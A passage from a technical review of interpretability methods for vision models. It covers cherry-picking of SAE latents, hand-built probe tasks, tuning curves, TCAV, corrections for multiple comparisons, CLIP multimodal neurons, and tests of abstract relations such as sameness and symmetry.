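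Chatzoudis and colleagues went beyond the top images and counted how often each latent was active on each species. They describe latent 511's top images as birds with a grey upper part and a white underpart. The latent was active on 29 of 30 western gulls and almost never on warblers or hummingbirds, which fits that description. But it was also active on 93.3% of Heermann's gulls, which are grey underneath, 76.7% of ivory gulls, which are white all over, and 76.7% of mallards. The latent seems better described as responding to gulls and similar water birds.

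For latent 3067, they describe the shared attributes as a white throat and black eyes, and conclude that it detects this pattern across unrelated species. The counts only weakly support this. Four of the five species that activated it most often were kingfishers, led by the ringed kingfisher, which activated it in 60% of its photographs. CUB also includes white-throated sparrows, but they aren't among the ten species listed. The last of those ten is at 10%, so the latent must be inactive on at least 90% of the white-throated sparrow photographs.

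Chatzoudis and colleagues say they don't aim to show that people can interpret SAE features. Their main result, the improvement in classification, doesn't depend on these two readings.

### Whether one good example is enough

The case against relying on chosen examples predates the widespread use of SAEs in this field. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that a vivid picture makes people feel strongly that they understand the network, whether or not it represents the network faithfully. Researchers inspecting pictures also have many choices about what to include and how to analyse it, and each choice lets them favour the result they expect. Leavitt and Morcos advise readers to be most sceptical of the examples that seem most intuitive.

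Leavitt and Morcos object mainly to the claims that such examples are used to support. A claim is falsifiable if some possible result would count against it. The claim that selective neurons (those that respond to one particular thing) are the foundation of a network fails this test, because nobody has said what a network without that foundation would do. The claim that such neurons exist is falsifiable, but Leavitt and Morcos consider it weak. Finding some doesn't show that the network needs them or has more of them than chance would produce.

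A stronger claim predicts what happens when someone changes the network. For example, removing neurons that are selective for curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, and removing the most selective ones should reduce it most. It is even better to test this against a rival explanation, for example that the network relies more on directions spread over many neurons. Leavitt and Morcos describe a striking example that failed this kind of test. A neuron in a language model was selective for whether a text was positive or negative, but other researchers found that removing it hardly affected the model's ability to tell the two apart.

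One defense of hand-picking is that some questions need only one example. If someone doubts that a vision model can contain a curve detector, one well-tested curve detector is enough to show that one can, no matter how researchers found it. Olah and colleagues chose their neurons by hand, but that doesn't weaken their seven arguments that the neurons detect curves. Hand-picking is also better than random sampling for finding rare features. If a kind of latent makes up 1% of the dictionary, a random sample of 20 latents has only an 18% chance of including one.

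This reply is right only if "well-tested" means tested on images that played no part in the search. If a researcher tests 32,000 latents for a link with some label, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 1,600 will pass even if none has a real link. Likewise, when someone picks the latent that does best on a hand-made test, it may have done well by luck. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), which studies how vision-language models judge hazards on construction sites, guards against this by splitting its data. It uses one part to rank latents by how well they separate images with and without workers, excavators and dangerous situations, and the other to evaluate them.

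*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes picking features that "look interpretable" as a common practice and replaces it with a statistical test. The test compares each latent with a *knockoff*, an artificial copy of its activations that keeps the correlations between latents but has no link of its own with the label. A latent passes only if it predicts the label clearly better than its knockoff does, which limits the expected share of false positives among the latents that pass. In one layer of a language model, about 25% of the highly active latents passed. The paper calls the other 75% noise or spurious correlations, but some of them could still have a real link with the label, because the test doesn't limit how many real links it misses.

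Confirming an example does not answer Leavitt and Morcos's question of whether the feature is important. The aircraft latents exist and have recognisable themes, but removing any single one did not change the classifier's answers.

### Ways to make selection fairer

The simplest remedy is to admit that the examples are chosen and then show some that aren't. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), which studies a language model, labels the examples in its opening figure as cherry-picked. It then shows the first four latents of the dictionary, whatever they look like. One combines two unrelated groups of words, "world" and "global" in one and "believe" and "feel" in the other. Four latents are far too few to estimate how common any kind of latent is, but they give readers some idea of what an ordinary one looks like.

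Claims about typical latents need random samples, because chosen examples can't support them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, compares 100 random latents with 100 random neurons. Another model writes an explanation of each and uses it to predict activations on unseen text. The latents were significantly more interpretable on average than the neurons.

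Judges should also not know which method produced the feature they are rating. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* mixed displays of randomly chosen SAE latents and neurons, 640 per layer, and had researchers rate each one as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable without knowing which came from the SAE. Because the researchers might still recognise the style of an SAE latent, 16 people from outside the field also rated displays. Both groups found latents more interpretable than neurons in every layer. This is the best evidence among these vision studies that the advantage of SAEs isn't just a result of which latents people choose to show.

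A browser that includes every latent lets readers check for themselves. *Case Study* came with a live demonstration and the trained SAE, so anyone can look at latents that Daujotas didn't mention. This matters because Daujotas admits choosing samples that seemed interesting and perhaps missing unexpected behaviour as a result. But readers also tend to stop at interesting latents, so a browser works best with a button that opens a random one.

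Another approach is to start from a random image instead of a latent. A program finds the latents most active on that image and shows the grid of top-activating images for each. Because the random image determines which latents appear, nobody can pick them for their appealing grids. Researchers can also turn this into a game in which players see only the grids and guess what the hidden image contains. If players usually succeed, the strongest latents on ordinary images must carry usable information.

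However, the game is biased toward latents that are active on many images and strongly active on the hidden one. A latent active on 10% of images is 1,000 times as likely to be active on the hidden image as one active on 0.01%, so rare latents seldom appear. In Daujotas's SAE, about 60 latents are active on an average image, so a game that showed only the five strongest would leave out about 55. Players may also need only one or two clear grids to guess correctly, so their success doesn't show that all the grids were readable.

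Most of these remedies work better if researchers write down their rules before they look, including which SAE and layer they will use, how many latents they will draw, the random seed (the number that determines the draw) and what will count as coherent. The standard for coherence can change the result a great deal. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model of protein structure, tests each latent by having a judge find the one false example among five, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. In the paper, a latent counts as interpretable only if accuracy reaches 50%, but 61 of the 141 latents would pass a looser rule that required only accuracy significantly better than guessing.

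The same paper reports that it drew 150 latents, 50 from each of three bands between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activation frequency, and kept the 141 that passed a further filter. An earlier comparison had used latents that were active more often. Almost none of those were clearly interpretable, and the comparison found no difference between latents that came back in other training runs and latents that didn't. Without these details, a reader might take the 141 latents for a sample of the whole dictionary.

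## How to build a probe task by hand

To build a probe task, a researcher starts from a concept, makes or collects images with and without it, and looks for features that separate the two sets, though there may be none. This differs from using a grid, where the researcher starts from a feature and tries to work out what it means.

A probe task starts from the concept, so unlike a grid of top-activating images, it includes images that contain the concept but don't activate the feature. It can also cover cases that seldom occur in photographs, another weakness of grids. But it tests only the concept the researcher thought of, so a feature that passes a test for curves may also respond to something the test left out.

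### Tuning curves

In the simplest probe task, the researcher draws an image, changes one property in small steps, and plots a unit's activation against that property. Neuroscientists call this plot a *tuning curve*. A peak shows which value activates the unit most, a narrow peak means the unit is selective, and a flat line means the property makes no difference.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studied ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1 that seemed to detect curves. Many of the photographs that activated one neuron most showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. Clear curves are also rare in photographs, and they come without labels for angle or radius. Cammarata and colleagues therefore drew their own curves, varying the orientation and curvature, and recorded the activation for each combination. The drawings activated the neuron up to 24 standard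 deviations above its average on photographs, although they contained no clocks. Changing the colour made little difference to the activation.

They also needed a comparison shape, because a neuron that responds to any line with the right slope would respond to curves too. They chose angles, each made of two straight lines that meet at a point. The neuron did respond to angles, most strongly when the angle came closest to its preferred curve. But in a series of shapes that changed gradually from an angle to an arc, its strongest activation rose as the shape became rounder, so the neuron prefers curves.

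Barely visible changes in a drawing's orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations. A test with only one drawing per condition could therefore give a misleading result by chance.

Drawings can't replace photographs, though. When tested with drawings, one neuron in a later layer seemed to detect upward-facing curves but also responded oddly at two other angles. The photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so Cammarata and colleagues consider it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. To check a neuron from the earlier layer against photographs, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing the activations. The neuron's activations clearly separated the groups. Some images that activated the neuron but seemed to have no curve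 turned out to contain a faint one.

Other researchers can reuse a set of drawings to test other features. Gorton tested SAE latents on the same kind of curves, so their responses could be compared directly with those of the neurons. This helped to explain a neuron that responds to curves at two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into two latents that each respond to one orientation and a third that responds to both. When Gorton trained SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty, the third latent's peak activation fell and those of the other two rose, which suggests that the third latent's double response was partly a fault of the SAE. Stimuli can also come from another field. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* reuses 362 shapes from research on neurons in the brain.

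Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, apply the method to whole vision transformers. Their images are gratings, patches of blurred stripes that fade out at the edges. They use 36 orientations, five stripe widths and four positions of the stripes, which makes 720 images. For each unit, they combine the responses to the four positions, so that the exact place of a stripe doesn't matter, and get one tuning curve for each stripe width. They then summarise each curve with an *orientation selectivity index*:

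$$\text{OSI} = \frac{\left|\sum_k r_k\, e^{2i\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k r_k}$$

Here $r_k$ is the response at orientation $\theta_k$ minus the unit's smallest response. The term $e^{2i\theta_k}$ is an arrow of length 1 that points at twice the angle, because stripes look the same after half a turn. Suppose a unit has values of 6, 1, 0 and 1 at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. The doubled angles are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, so the two arrows of length 1 cancel and an arrow of length 6 remains. The values add up to 8, so the index is 6/8 = 0.75. A unit with values of 6, 0, 6 and 0 scores zero because its two arrows cancel, even though it responds more strongly to two orientations than to the others. It's therefore worth looking at some of the curves as well as the index.

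Mohan and colleagues keep the stripe width that gives each unit its highest index, so every unit has five chances to look selective. To correct for this, they shuffle the orientation labels many times, each time recalculating the index for all five widths and keeping the highest value. A unit counts as selective if fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce an index as high as the real labels do. Up to about 5% of units unrelated to orientation would still pass, so the share of selective units should be compared with a baseline. For one model trained on captioned images, Mohan and colleagues use a network with random weights as the baseline. Training increased the number of selective units in the early and middle layers and reduced selectivity in the deep ones.

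### Example images against random images

Some concepts, such as "knitted" or "lab coat", are hard to draw from a formula. Researchers can collect examples of them instead. The best-known method of this kind is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find out whether stripes matter when a classifier recognises zebras, a researcher takes these steps:

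1. Collect images of striped things and a set of random images.
2. Run the model on both sets and record the activity of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction that points from the random side to the striped side is the *concept activation vector*, $v$.
4. For each zebra photograph $x$, calculate whether a small push along $v$ would raise the model's score for "zebra".
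5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which it would.

If $f(x)$ is the layer's activity and $h$ is the function that turns this activity into the zebra score, the effect of the push is

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

and the TCAV score is the share of photographs with $S(x) > 0$. A score near 1 means that the concept nearly always favours the class, and a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect. The method answers two different questions. The accuracy of the linear classifier shows whether the layer contains information about stripes, and the TCAV score shows whether the model's answer is sensitive to it.

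Even a random set of images gives a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random images, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer, a direction for "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) uses a stricter comparison. It also calculates scores for directions that separate one random set from another, and requires the concept's average score to differ from the average for these random directions with a p-value below 0.01.

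A small number of examples can be enough. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from a search engine and found that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with earlier synthetic images of dumbbells, which showed an arm holding the weight.

A result can pass the test and still be unimportant. If the 500 scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, their average has a standard error of only 0.0045, so even an average of 0.52 would be highly significant. A more serious problem is that only the random images change between runs. If every picture of stripes shows clothing, all 500 directions will partly represent clothing, and the test can't reveal it. Sorting other pictures by the direction can help expose this kind of problem. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a direction for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes,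 which suggests that the direction had picked up suits or ties.

Collecting more images doesn't always make the score stable. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) show in *α-TCAV* that when a concept has little or no effect, $S(x)$ stays close to zero, so small errors in the direction can change its sign. More images make the direction more accurate, but the score can remain as unstable as a coin toss because it counts only signs. They replace the yes-or-no count with a graded one, in which a value near zero counts as about half.

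### Two classes and a few latents

TCAV builds a new direction for each concept. A researcher can test whether an SAE has already isolated a concept by sorting images into two classes and checking how well a few latents separate them. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, used 180 such tasks about simple shapes.

Each of their images is 64 pixels wide and has one shape in each quarter, chosen at random from eight. Two of the shapes, a rectangle and a diagonal line, look different in two orientations when turned by 90 degrees, and the other six in four. These choices produce four kinds of question:

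| Question | Number of tasks | Images where the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is this shape anywhere in the image? | 8 | about 58% |
| Is it there in this orientation? | 28 | 87% to 89% |
| Is it in this quarter? | 32 | 87% to 89% |
| Is it in this quarter and this orientation? | 112 | 97% |

Erdogan and Lucic studied two small networks that compress such images into 256 numbers and then reconstruct them. They trained several SAEs on those numbers. For each task, they kept the latents whose activations differed most between the two classes (32 in the main results) and trained three types of classifier on them. The best type overall combines many small decision trees. They scored it with F1, which is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of "yes" answers that are correct and $R$ is the share of true cases found. For the task in the last row of the table, a classifier that always answered "no"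 would be right 97% of the time but have an F1 of zero.

The aim was to compare ordinary SAEs with a new type, trained to give the same latents for an image in all four rotations. A separate matrix then turns the reconstruction back to the image's original rotation. The new SAE's latents did best on the eight questions about whether a shape is present anywhere, and in some settings they matched or beat the model's full activity. They did worse on questions about position and orientation. This was expected because the training had removed that information, so it is a useful check on the tasks. When Erdogan and Lucic tested the reconstructions instead of the latents, the new SAE beat the ordinary ones on all four kinds of question.

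A good score here means that 32 latents together contain the answer, not that any single latent follows the shape, since the trees can combine 32 weak clues. The tasks use the same eight shapes throughout, and the SAEs were trained on images of those shapes, so a latent can succeed by matching a familiar pattern. These tasks are good enough for comparing SAEs, but a test of an abstract concept such as sameness or symmetry has to be stricter.

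### Rules for the design

The clearest published rules for testing abstraction come from work on language models. In *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?*, An, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a model on one task and then on another that followed the same grammar with entirely different words. If the model had learned the grammar, the first task should help with the second. If it had only memorised combinations of words, it shouldn't. They give four principles:

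- The two tasks should share no surface details.
- They should share the abstract concept.
- The second task should be too hard to learn fully from its own examples, or the help from the first won't be visible.
- A contrast task should keep the surface details of the first task and change the concept.

The language model T5 got 18.7% of the test items right without the first task and 71.9% with it. After the contrast task it got 16.0%, so the improvement came from the grammar and not just from extra training. An and colleagues retrained the whole model, whereas a researcher who tests visual features leaves the model unchanged. The principles still apply if the researcher chooses a feature on one set of images, in place of the first task, and tests it on another set, in place of the second.

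For images, the most important rule is to vary everything except the concept. Otherwise a feature can separate the classes by responding to something that tends to appear with the concept. *ICON decomposition* (2026) gives an example from celebrity photographs, where beards and neckties appear almost only on men. The concept activation vectors for beards and neckties pointed in nearly the same direction, and pushing an image generator towards "necktie" also added facial hair.

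Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how well a probe can detect an object from the things that usually accompany it. For each of 148 objects, they trained a probe on 50 photographs with the object and 50 without. They then collected photographs that the probe had wrongly classified as containing the object, and trained a second probe to recognise those. The second probe's training set contained no images of the object, yet the probe detected the object in new photographs with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first probe and 50% for guessing. A researcher who saw only the 74% figure might well conclude that the second probe had found the concept.

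It also helps to show the concept in several shapes, colours, textures or drawing styles. To look for lighting features in DINOv3, Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D objects, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while moving an artificial sun around them. They ranked their blocks of directions by how consistently each one followed the lighting across all the objects. One block followed the amount of sunlight reaching the object, and another followed the amount of shadow. If they had used only the teapot, a block that responded to a bright spout could have ranked just as high.

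Classes of equal size make scores easier to interpret, because always giving the same answer then scores 50%. An and colleagues balanced the true and false answers in one of their tasks because networks easily learn which answer is more common. If the classes must be unequal, a researcher should report the rates of missed cases and false alarms separately. Gale and colleagues argue that measures based on these two rates are the best way to judge a single unit.

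A control task shows how much of a score comes from the procedure. The researcher keeps the images and the method but sorts the images by a rule unrelated to the concept, such as a coin toss. If the best latent does almost as well on the control, the original score is weak evidence. Hewitt and Liang introduced a measure for language models called *selectivity*, the gap between a probe's scores on the real task and on a control. An and colleagues liken their contrast task to this measure.

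Finally, the researcher should test the chosen feature on a surface form that wasn't used to choose it. New images of the same form guard against a feature that scored well by chance, but a new form also guards against one that responds to, say, black circles on white paper.

### The best of 10,000 latents

The latent that does best on a hand-made test may just have been lucky, and a short calculation shows how easily this happens. Suppose a task has 40 images, 20 in each class, and none of the 10,000 latents has anything to do with the concept. Each latent's answer on each image is then like a coin toss. The chance that a given latent gets at least 32 of the 40 right is

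$$P(X \ge 32) = \frac{1}{2^{40}} \sum_{k=32}^{40} \binom{40}{k} \approx 0.000091$$

This is about 1 in 11,000. With 10,000 latents, a researcher should expect about one useless latent (0.91 on average) to score at least 32, or 80%. If the latents are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 60%.

Testing the chosen latent on 40 new images solves this, since a useless latent will get 32 or more right again only about once in 11,000 tries. The pass mark can even be lowered to 26, which a useless latent reaches about 4% of the time and a latent that is truly right on 80% of images reaches more than 99% of the time.

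The calculation assumes that a latent's answers on different images are independent, which is not true of near-copies. Suppose the 40 images are really ten drawings, each in four slightly shifted versions, and a latent always gives the same answer for all four. It then reaches 32 correct answers if it is right on at least eight of the ten drawings, which has a 5.5% chance of happening by luck. About 547 of the 10,000 useless latents would reach that score. Forty images that differ in many ways are therefore much better evidence than near-copies.

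Real searches also give luck more room than a coin toss does. A latent produces an activation instead of a yes or no, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off, and usually takes the one that works best for each latent. If the 40 activations are all different and unrelated to the classes, the chance that some cut-off gets at least 32 right is

$$\binom{40}{8} \Big/ \binom{40}{20} \approx 0.00056$$

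or about 1 in 1,800. The expected number of lucky latents rises from 0.91 to 5.6. It doubles to about 11 if the researcher also accepts latents that are *less* active when the concept is present. SAE latents that are zero on most of the images have fewer useful cut-offs, so they would succeed less often. On the new images, the researcher has to keep the same cut-off.

When there are too few images for a second set, shuffling the labels gives a fair comparison. The researcher shuffles the class labels, repeats the whole search, and records the best score, perhaps 1,000 times. The real best score should beat nearly all of the shuffled ones. Mohan and colleagues do this for their five stripe widths. The method works even if many latents resemble one another, but near-copies of an image have to keep the same label. Shuffling protects only against luck, so a latent that follows a confound will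 still beat the shuffled scores easily.

### A worked example: one shape inside another

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether any latent tracks the concept "one shape lies inside another". They first need an exact definition, because people might disagree about whether a ball in an open box counts. Under a strict definition, the smaller shape does not touch the larger shape's outline, and every path from the smaller shape to the edge of the picture crosses that outline.

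An obvious first attempt is to draw two pictures, one with a white circle inside a filled black square and one with a black circle beside the same square. These pictures differ in almost every simple property, including the circle's color, the amount of black, whether the shapes overlap, and how much room they take up. A latent that responded to any of these could get a perfect score.

Drawing both shapes as outlines of the same thickness removes the differences in colour and ink area. If the larger shape is always a rectangle and the smaller always a circle, and their sizes vary in the same way in both classes, size doesn't distinguish the classes either.

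Overlap takes more thought, because a shape inside another always overlaps the area that the other encloses. The researcher can add pictures in which the circle crosses the rectangle's outline. The areas then overlap, but the circle isn't inside. These pictures have a telltale sign of their own, the crossing lines, so they should make up only half of the "not inside" class. With 20 pictures of a circle inside, ten of a circle beside and ten of a circle crossing the line, features that follow the wrong property would get these results:

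| What the feature follows | Inside (20) | Beside (10) | Crossing (10) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shape inside another | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Overlapping areas | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Absence of crossing lines | 20 | 0 | 10 | 30 |

Neither shortcut gets above 75% without some luck. The researcher should still report the three groups separately, because a total of 30 doesn't show that the feature failed completely on one of them.

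Distance is another clue, since a circle inside a square is usually closer to the square's centre than a circle beside the square. A long rectangle solves this because circles inside and outside it can be the same distance from its centre. In a rectangle 160 pixels long and 40 high, a circle can be 40 or 60 pixels from the centre, measured along the length. A circle above the rectangle can be 40 pixels from the centre if it is directly above it, or 60 if it is 40 pixels up and about 45 to one side. Circles that cross the long side can be at these distances too.

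The amount of line within the rectangle could still reveal the answer, because a whole circle has twice as much line as half a circle of the same size. Varying the diameter from 10 to 24 pixels makes the amounts overlap, since half of the largest circle has more line within the rectangle (about 38 pixels) than the whole of the smallest (about 31). The drawing is also taller when the circle is above the rectangle. Adding a short vertical bar above the rectangle in every picture, as high as the largest circle reaches, makes the overall height equal. The researcher then rotates and shifts each complete drawing at random, so that neither class is tied to a fixed place in the image.

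Before searching, the researcher decides how to reduce each latent's map of activations to one number, for example by taking the maximum, and whether low activations may count as evidence for the concept. They then find the latent and cut-off that classify the most pictures correctly. Suppose the best latent gets 35 of 40 right, including at least eight in each group of ten. The researcher then tests it on 40 new pictures with a different surface form, such as a star and an irregular closed loop drawn in coloured or dotted lines, taking the same precautions about distance, ink and crossing lines. A score of 33 would be good evidence that the latent responds to more than circles in rectangles, while a score of 21 would mean that its first result came from luck or from some detail of the first drawings.

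If no latent does well, the drawings may be to blame, because an SAE trained on photographs may have few latents that are active on thin lines. The researcher can test this with an easy task in the same style, such as telling circles from triangles. If some latent passes the easy task and none passes the hard one, the problem is probably the concept. Even then, the model may represent the relation across many latents, and a search for a single latent would miss it. If a latent does well, the researcher can compare it with an untrained baseline. If the best latent of an SAE trained on a network with random weights also gets 33 on the new pictures, some simple property of the drawings is still enough to solve the task.

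A latent that passes deserves one more test, a tuning curve. The researcher starts with a circle 16 pixels across in the middle of the rectangle and moves it straight up, two pixels at a time, until it is 40 pixels from the centre. The outlines touch when the circle has moved about 12 pixels and separate at about 28. If the latent responds to the circle being inside the rectangle, its activation should stay high for the first 12 pixels and then drop. If it responds to how close the circle is to the centre, its activation should start to fall at once. Since the curve neurons reacted sharply to tiny changes, the researcher should repeat the series with different sizes and rotations and average the results.

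## What hand-made tests have found about abstract concepts

A visual concept is *abstract* if its examples share a relation or a meaning and need not share any colour, texture or shape. For example, a circle inside a rectangle and a star inside an irregular loop may look quite different, and both are examples of "inside" only because of how the shapes are arranged. Sameness, symmetry and number are also relations. "Spider-Man" can be abstract too, since a photograph of the costume, a comic drawing and the written name share a meaning but look very different. "Striped" is not abstract in this sense, because stripes have a similar pattern wherever they occur.

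Abstraction is a matter of degree. A feature might track whether familiar shapes are the same but fail on new shapes, so researchers need to report how much their test examples differed from the familiar ones.

### Why a grid is weak evidence of a relation

Photographs are full of relations that people notice easily, but a feature's activation may not depend on them. Suppose a feature simply responds to shoes. Shoes usually come in matching pairs, so all nine images in its grid might show two identical objects, and a viewer hoping to find sameness would find it. Similarly, a grid for cups would show one thing inside another. A minimal pair can test whether the activation depends on the relation. If someone replaces one of two red shoes with a blue one and the activation stays the same, the feature doesn't detect sameness.

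Highlighting the active region of an image helps less than usual for abstract concepts, because a relation such as "the same as", unlike a shoe, has no particular place in the image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that displays of top-activating images work only for features that are active in a particular place, and may fail for the rest.

### The multimodal neurons of CLIP

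In 2005, neuroscientists reported a neuron in the human brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes similar neurons in convolutional versions of CLIP. One responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man's costume, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to an image of the word "spider". The paper compares these neurons with a person detector from InceptionV1, which responds to photographed faces but not significantly to drawn faces or text.

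Written words are a good test of abstraction because a word looks nothing like the thing it names. Goh and colleagues made images of written English words and recorded which words activated each neuron most.

They also looked at images with activations well below the strongest. They drew these from equal intervals of activation, as in Gorton's later display, but included negative activations. For a neuron associated with Donald Trump, they sorted about 650 such images into categories by hand, without seeing the activations. For activations above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. The neuron also responded, more weakly, to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence.

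In the sorting, images about black and gay rights unexpectedly had strongly negative activations, but there were only four of them. The researchers therefore searched the web for the two terms and took the first ten images for each before looking at any activations. These images also had negative activations. In another test, they searched for eleven public figures "giving a speech at a microphone", which kept the setting similar while the person changed.

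Goh and colleagues sorted more than 400 images for a neuron associated with East Africa. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations, which are far more common, mostly had to do with people's ethnicity. A grid of only the top-activating images would therefore have been misleading.

Some of their other interpretations have weaker evidence. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same work, lists three neurons that "appear to count". The team grouped neurons into families such as counting by looking at top photographs, synthetic images and words, so a viewer could have read the concept into them. Drawings of the same object in different numbers would have been a better test. A neuron can also respond to pictures and words that are only superficially related. One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name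 Philip, which have little in common except their spelling.

A neuron in CLIP responded to both piggy banks and dollar signs, which suggested that dollar signs might make CLIP mistake other things for piggy banks. Goh and colleagues tested this prediction by writing dollar signs across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and the classifier labelled 36.4% of them as piggy banks. When they wrote "trash" instead, it labelled 95.4% as waste containers. These results show that writing in an image affects the classifier's answer, but not how much of the effect passes through that one neuron.

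Since then, most researchers have moved from neurons to dictionaries of learned features. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) trains a version of CLIP with sparse features and compares the words and images that activate each feature most, from a set of 98,619 words and 80,000 images. For most features, the top words and top images agree in meaning, and the top images for "dog" and "cat" include photographs, logos and written text. Features that cover both pictures and writing are therefore not unique to the 2021 networks. For any single feature, though, top words and top images are weaker evidence than the blind sorting.

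### Same and different

Two objects can be the same whatever they look like, so sameness is a good test of abstraction. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, tested vision transformers on two tasks. In the identity task, each image contains two objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and the answer is "same" only if both shape and colour match.

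In the *relational match-to-sample* task, the model has to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. If one pair is two red circles and the other is two blue stars, the answer is "same", because both pairs consist of identical objects. If the second pair is a blue star and a green square, the answer is "different". No object has to match an object in the other pair. Children under six struggle with tasks of this kind.

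Lepori and colleagues first trained the models further on these tasks. CLIP and DINOv2 then got at least 97% of new test images right on both tasks. So the study shows what such models can learn, but not that CLIP had a feature for sameness before this training.

To find out how the models solved the tasks, the researchers changed their internal activity. They first looked for separate parts of the activity that hold shape and colour. Suppose an image shows a red square and a blue square. Replacing the blue square's colour part with one from a red object, while leaving its shape part alone, should make the model answer "same". This worked in CLIP's early layers, but no better than chance from layer 5 on.

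They then replaced the colour or shape parts of both objects with invented values. Two identical values should give the answer "same", and two different ones "different". This worked well when they made each value by adding the values of two real objects, and less well for values in between two real ones. It seldom worked for values drawn at random from the usual range, and never for completely random ones. The comparison therefore needs values fairly close to familiar ones, but it doesn't rely on a memorised list of objects.

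The last experiment comes closest to finding a feature. In the match-to-sample task, Lepori and colleagues trained a probe to tell whether a pair was the same or different, which gave them a direction for each answer. At layer 5, adding the "different" direction to a pair of identical objects reliably made the model treat the pair as different, whatever the objects were. As a control, they added the direction that a pair already matched, which had little effect. So the model used one direction for sameness and another for difference at this layer. DINOv2 gave similar results, but the other models did not.

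Models that separated shape from colour more cleanly also did better on new objects. Lepori and colleagues trained six models on images in which each shape came in only two colours, then tested them on new combinations and on entirely new shapes and colours. Models in which shape and colour could be swapped more cleanly did better on both tests.

A correlation across six models is weak evidence on its own. Lepori and colleagues therefore also trained models from scratch with extra goals. One rewarded a model for storing shape and colour separately. The other rewarded it for directing attention first within each object, then between the objects of a pair, and finally between pairs when there were two.

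| Task | Extra goal | New test images | New combinations of shape and colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | None | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Identity | Separate storage | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Identity | Staged attention | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Match-to-sample | None | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Match-to-sample | Separate storage | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Match-to-sample | Staged attention | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Match-to-sample | Both | 94.1% | 77.4% |

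Either goal was enough for the identity task, but match-to-sample needed both. This is better evidence that separate storage helps the model succeed, because the researchers changed it themselves. Even with both goals, the model did much worse on new combinations than on familiar ones, so what it learned was only partly abstract.

### Figure, ground and symmetry

People usually see one region of a picture as an object, the *figure*, and the rest as background, or *ground*. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines which visual cues separate the two in 25 vision transformers. For each model, the researchers trained a probe on photographs with one main object to tell whether a patch belonged to the figure or the ground. On new photographs, the probes classified about 96% to 98% of patches correctly.

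The researchers then applied the same probes, without retraining, to images in which they controlled the textures or single shape cues. In one set, a random shape is surrounded by background. In the symmetry set, curved edges divide the image into four columns, two neighbouring edges mirror each other, and the symmetric part counts as the figure. Finally, they trained new probes on each kind of image.

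| Test images | Best simple rule | Probes trained on photographs | Probes trained on the same kind of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with textures replaced | 94.4% | 85.8% to 98.6% | 96.4% to 99.7% |
| Surrounded shapes | 72.1% | 78.7% to 98.6% | 96.7% to 99.9% |
| Convex regions | 55.0% | 55.5% to 73.0% | 87.9% to 97.7% |
| Parallel stripes | 62.7% | 49.8% to 65.2% | 78.4% to 91.8% |
| Symmetric columns | 52.3% | 50.1% to 56.7% | 60.7% to 81.8% |

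The ranges cover all 25 models. The simple rules use only a region's size or position, and their scores are the baseline for the probes trained on photographs.

The probes trained on photographs stayed near chance on symmetry for every model, while the probes trained on symmetry did much better. The contrast was clearest for the large version of BEiT-3, a model trained on images and text. Its photograph-trained probe scored 98.6% on surrounded shapes but 50.1% on symmetry, where its symmetry-trained probe scored 80.2%.

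The two probes measure different things. Training on photographs fixes the direction that best separates objects from backgrounds in those photographs. A score near chance means that symmetry doesn't move a patch along this direction, but the model may still represent symmetry elsewhere. The result isn't necessarily a defect either, because researchers disagree about how much symmetry helps people pick out a figure.

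If a probe trained on symmetry reaches 80%, the patch tokens must contain information about which part of the image is symmetric. The two mirrored edges tend to lie in different patches, so information must have travelled between patches. But the score doesn't show that the model uses this information. It also doesn't show that a neuron or SAE latent for symmetry exists, because the probe can learn a new direction that combines all the coordinates of a token.

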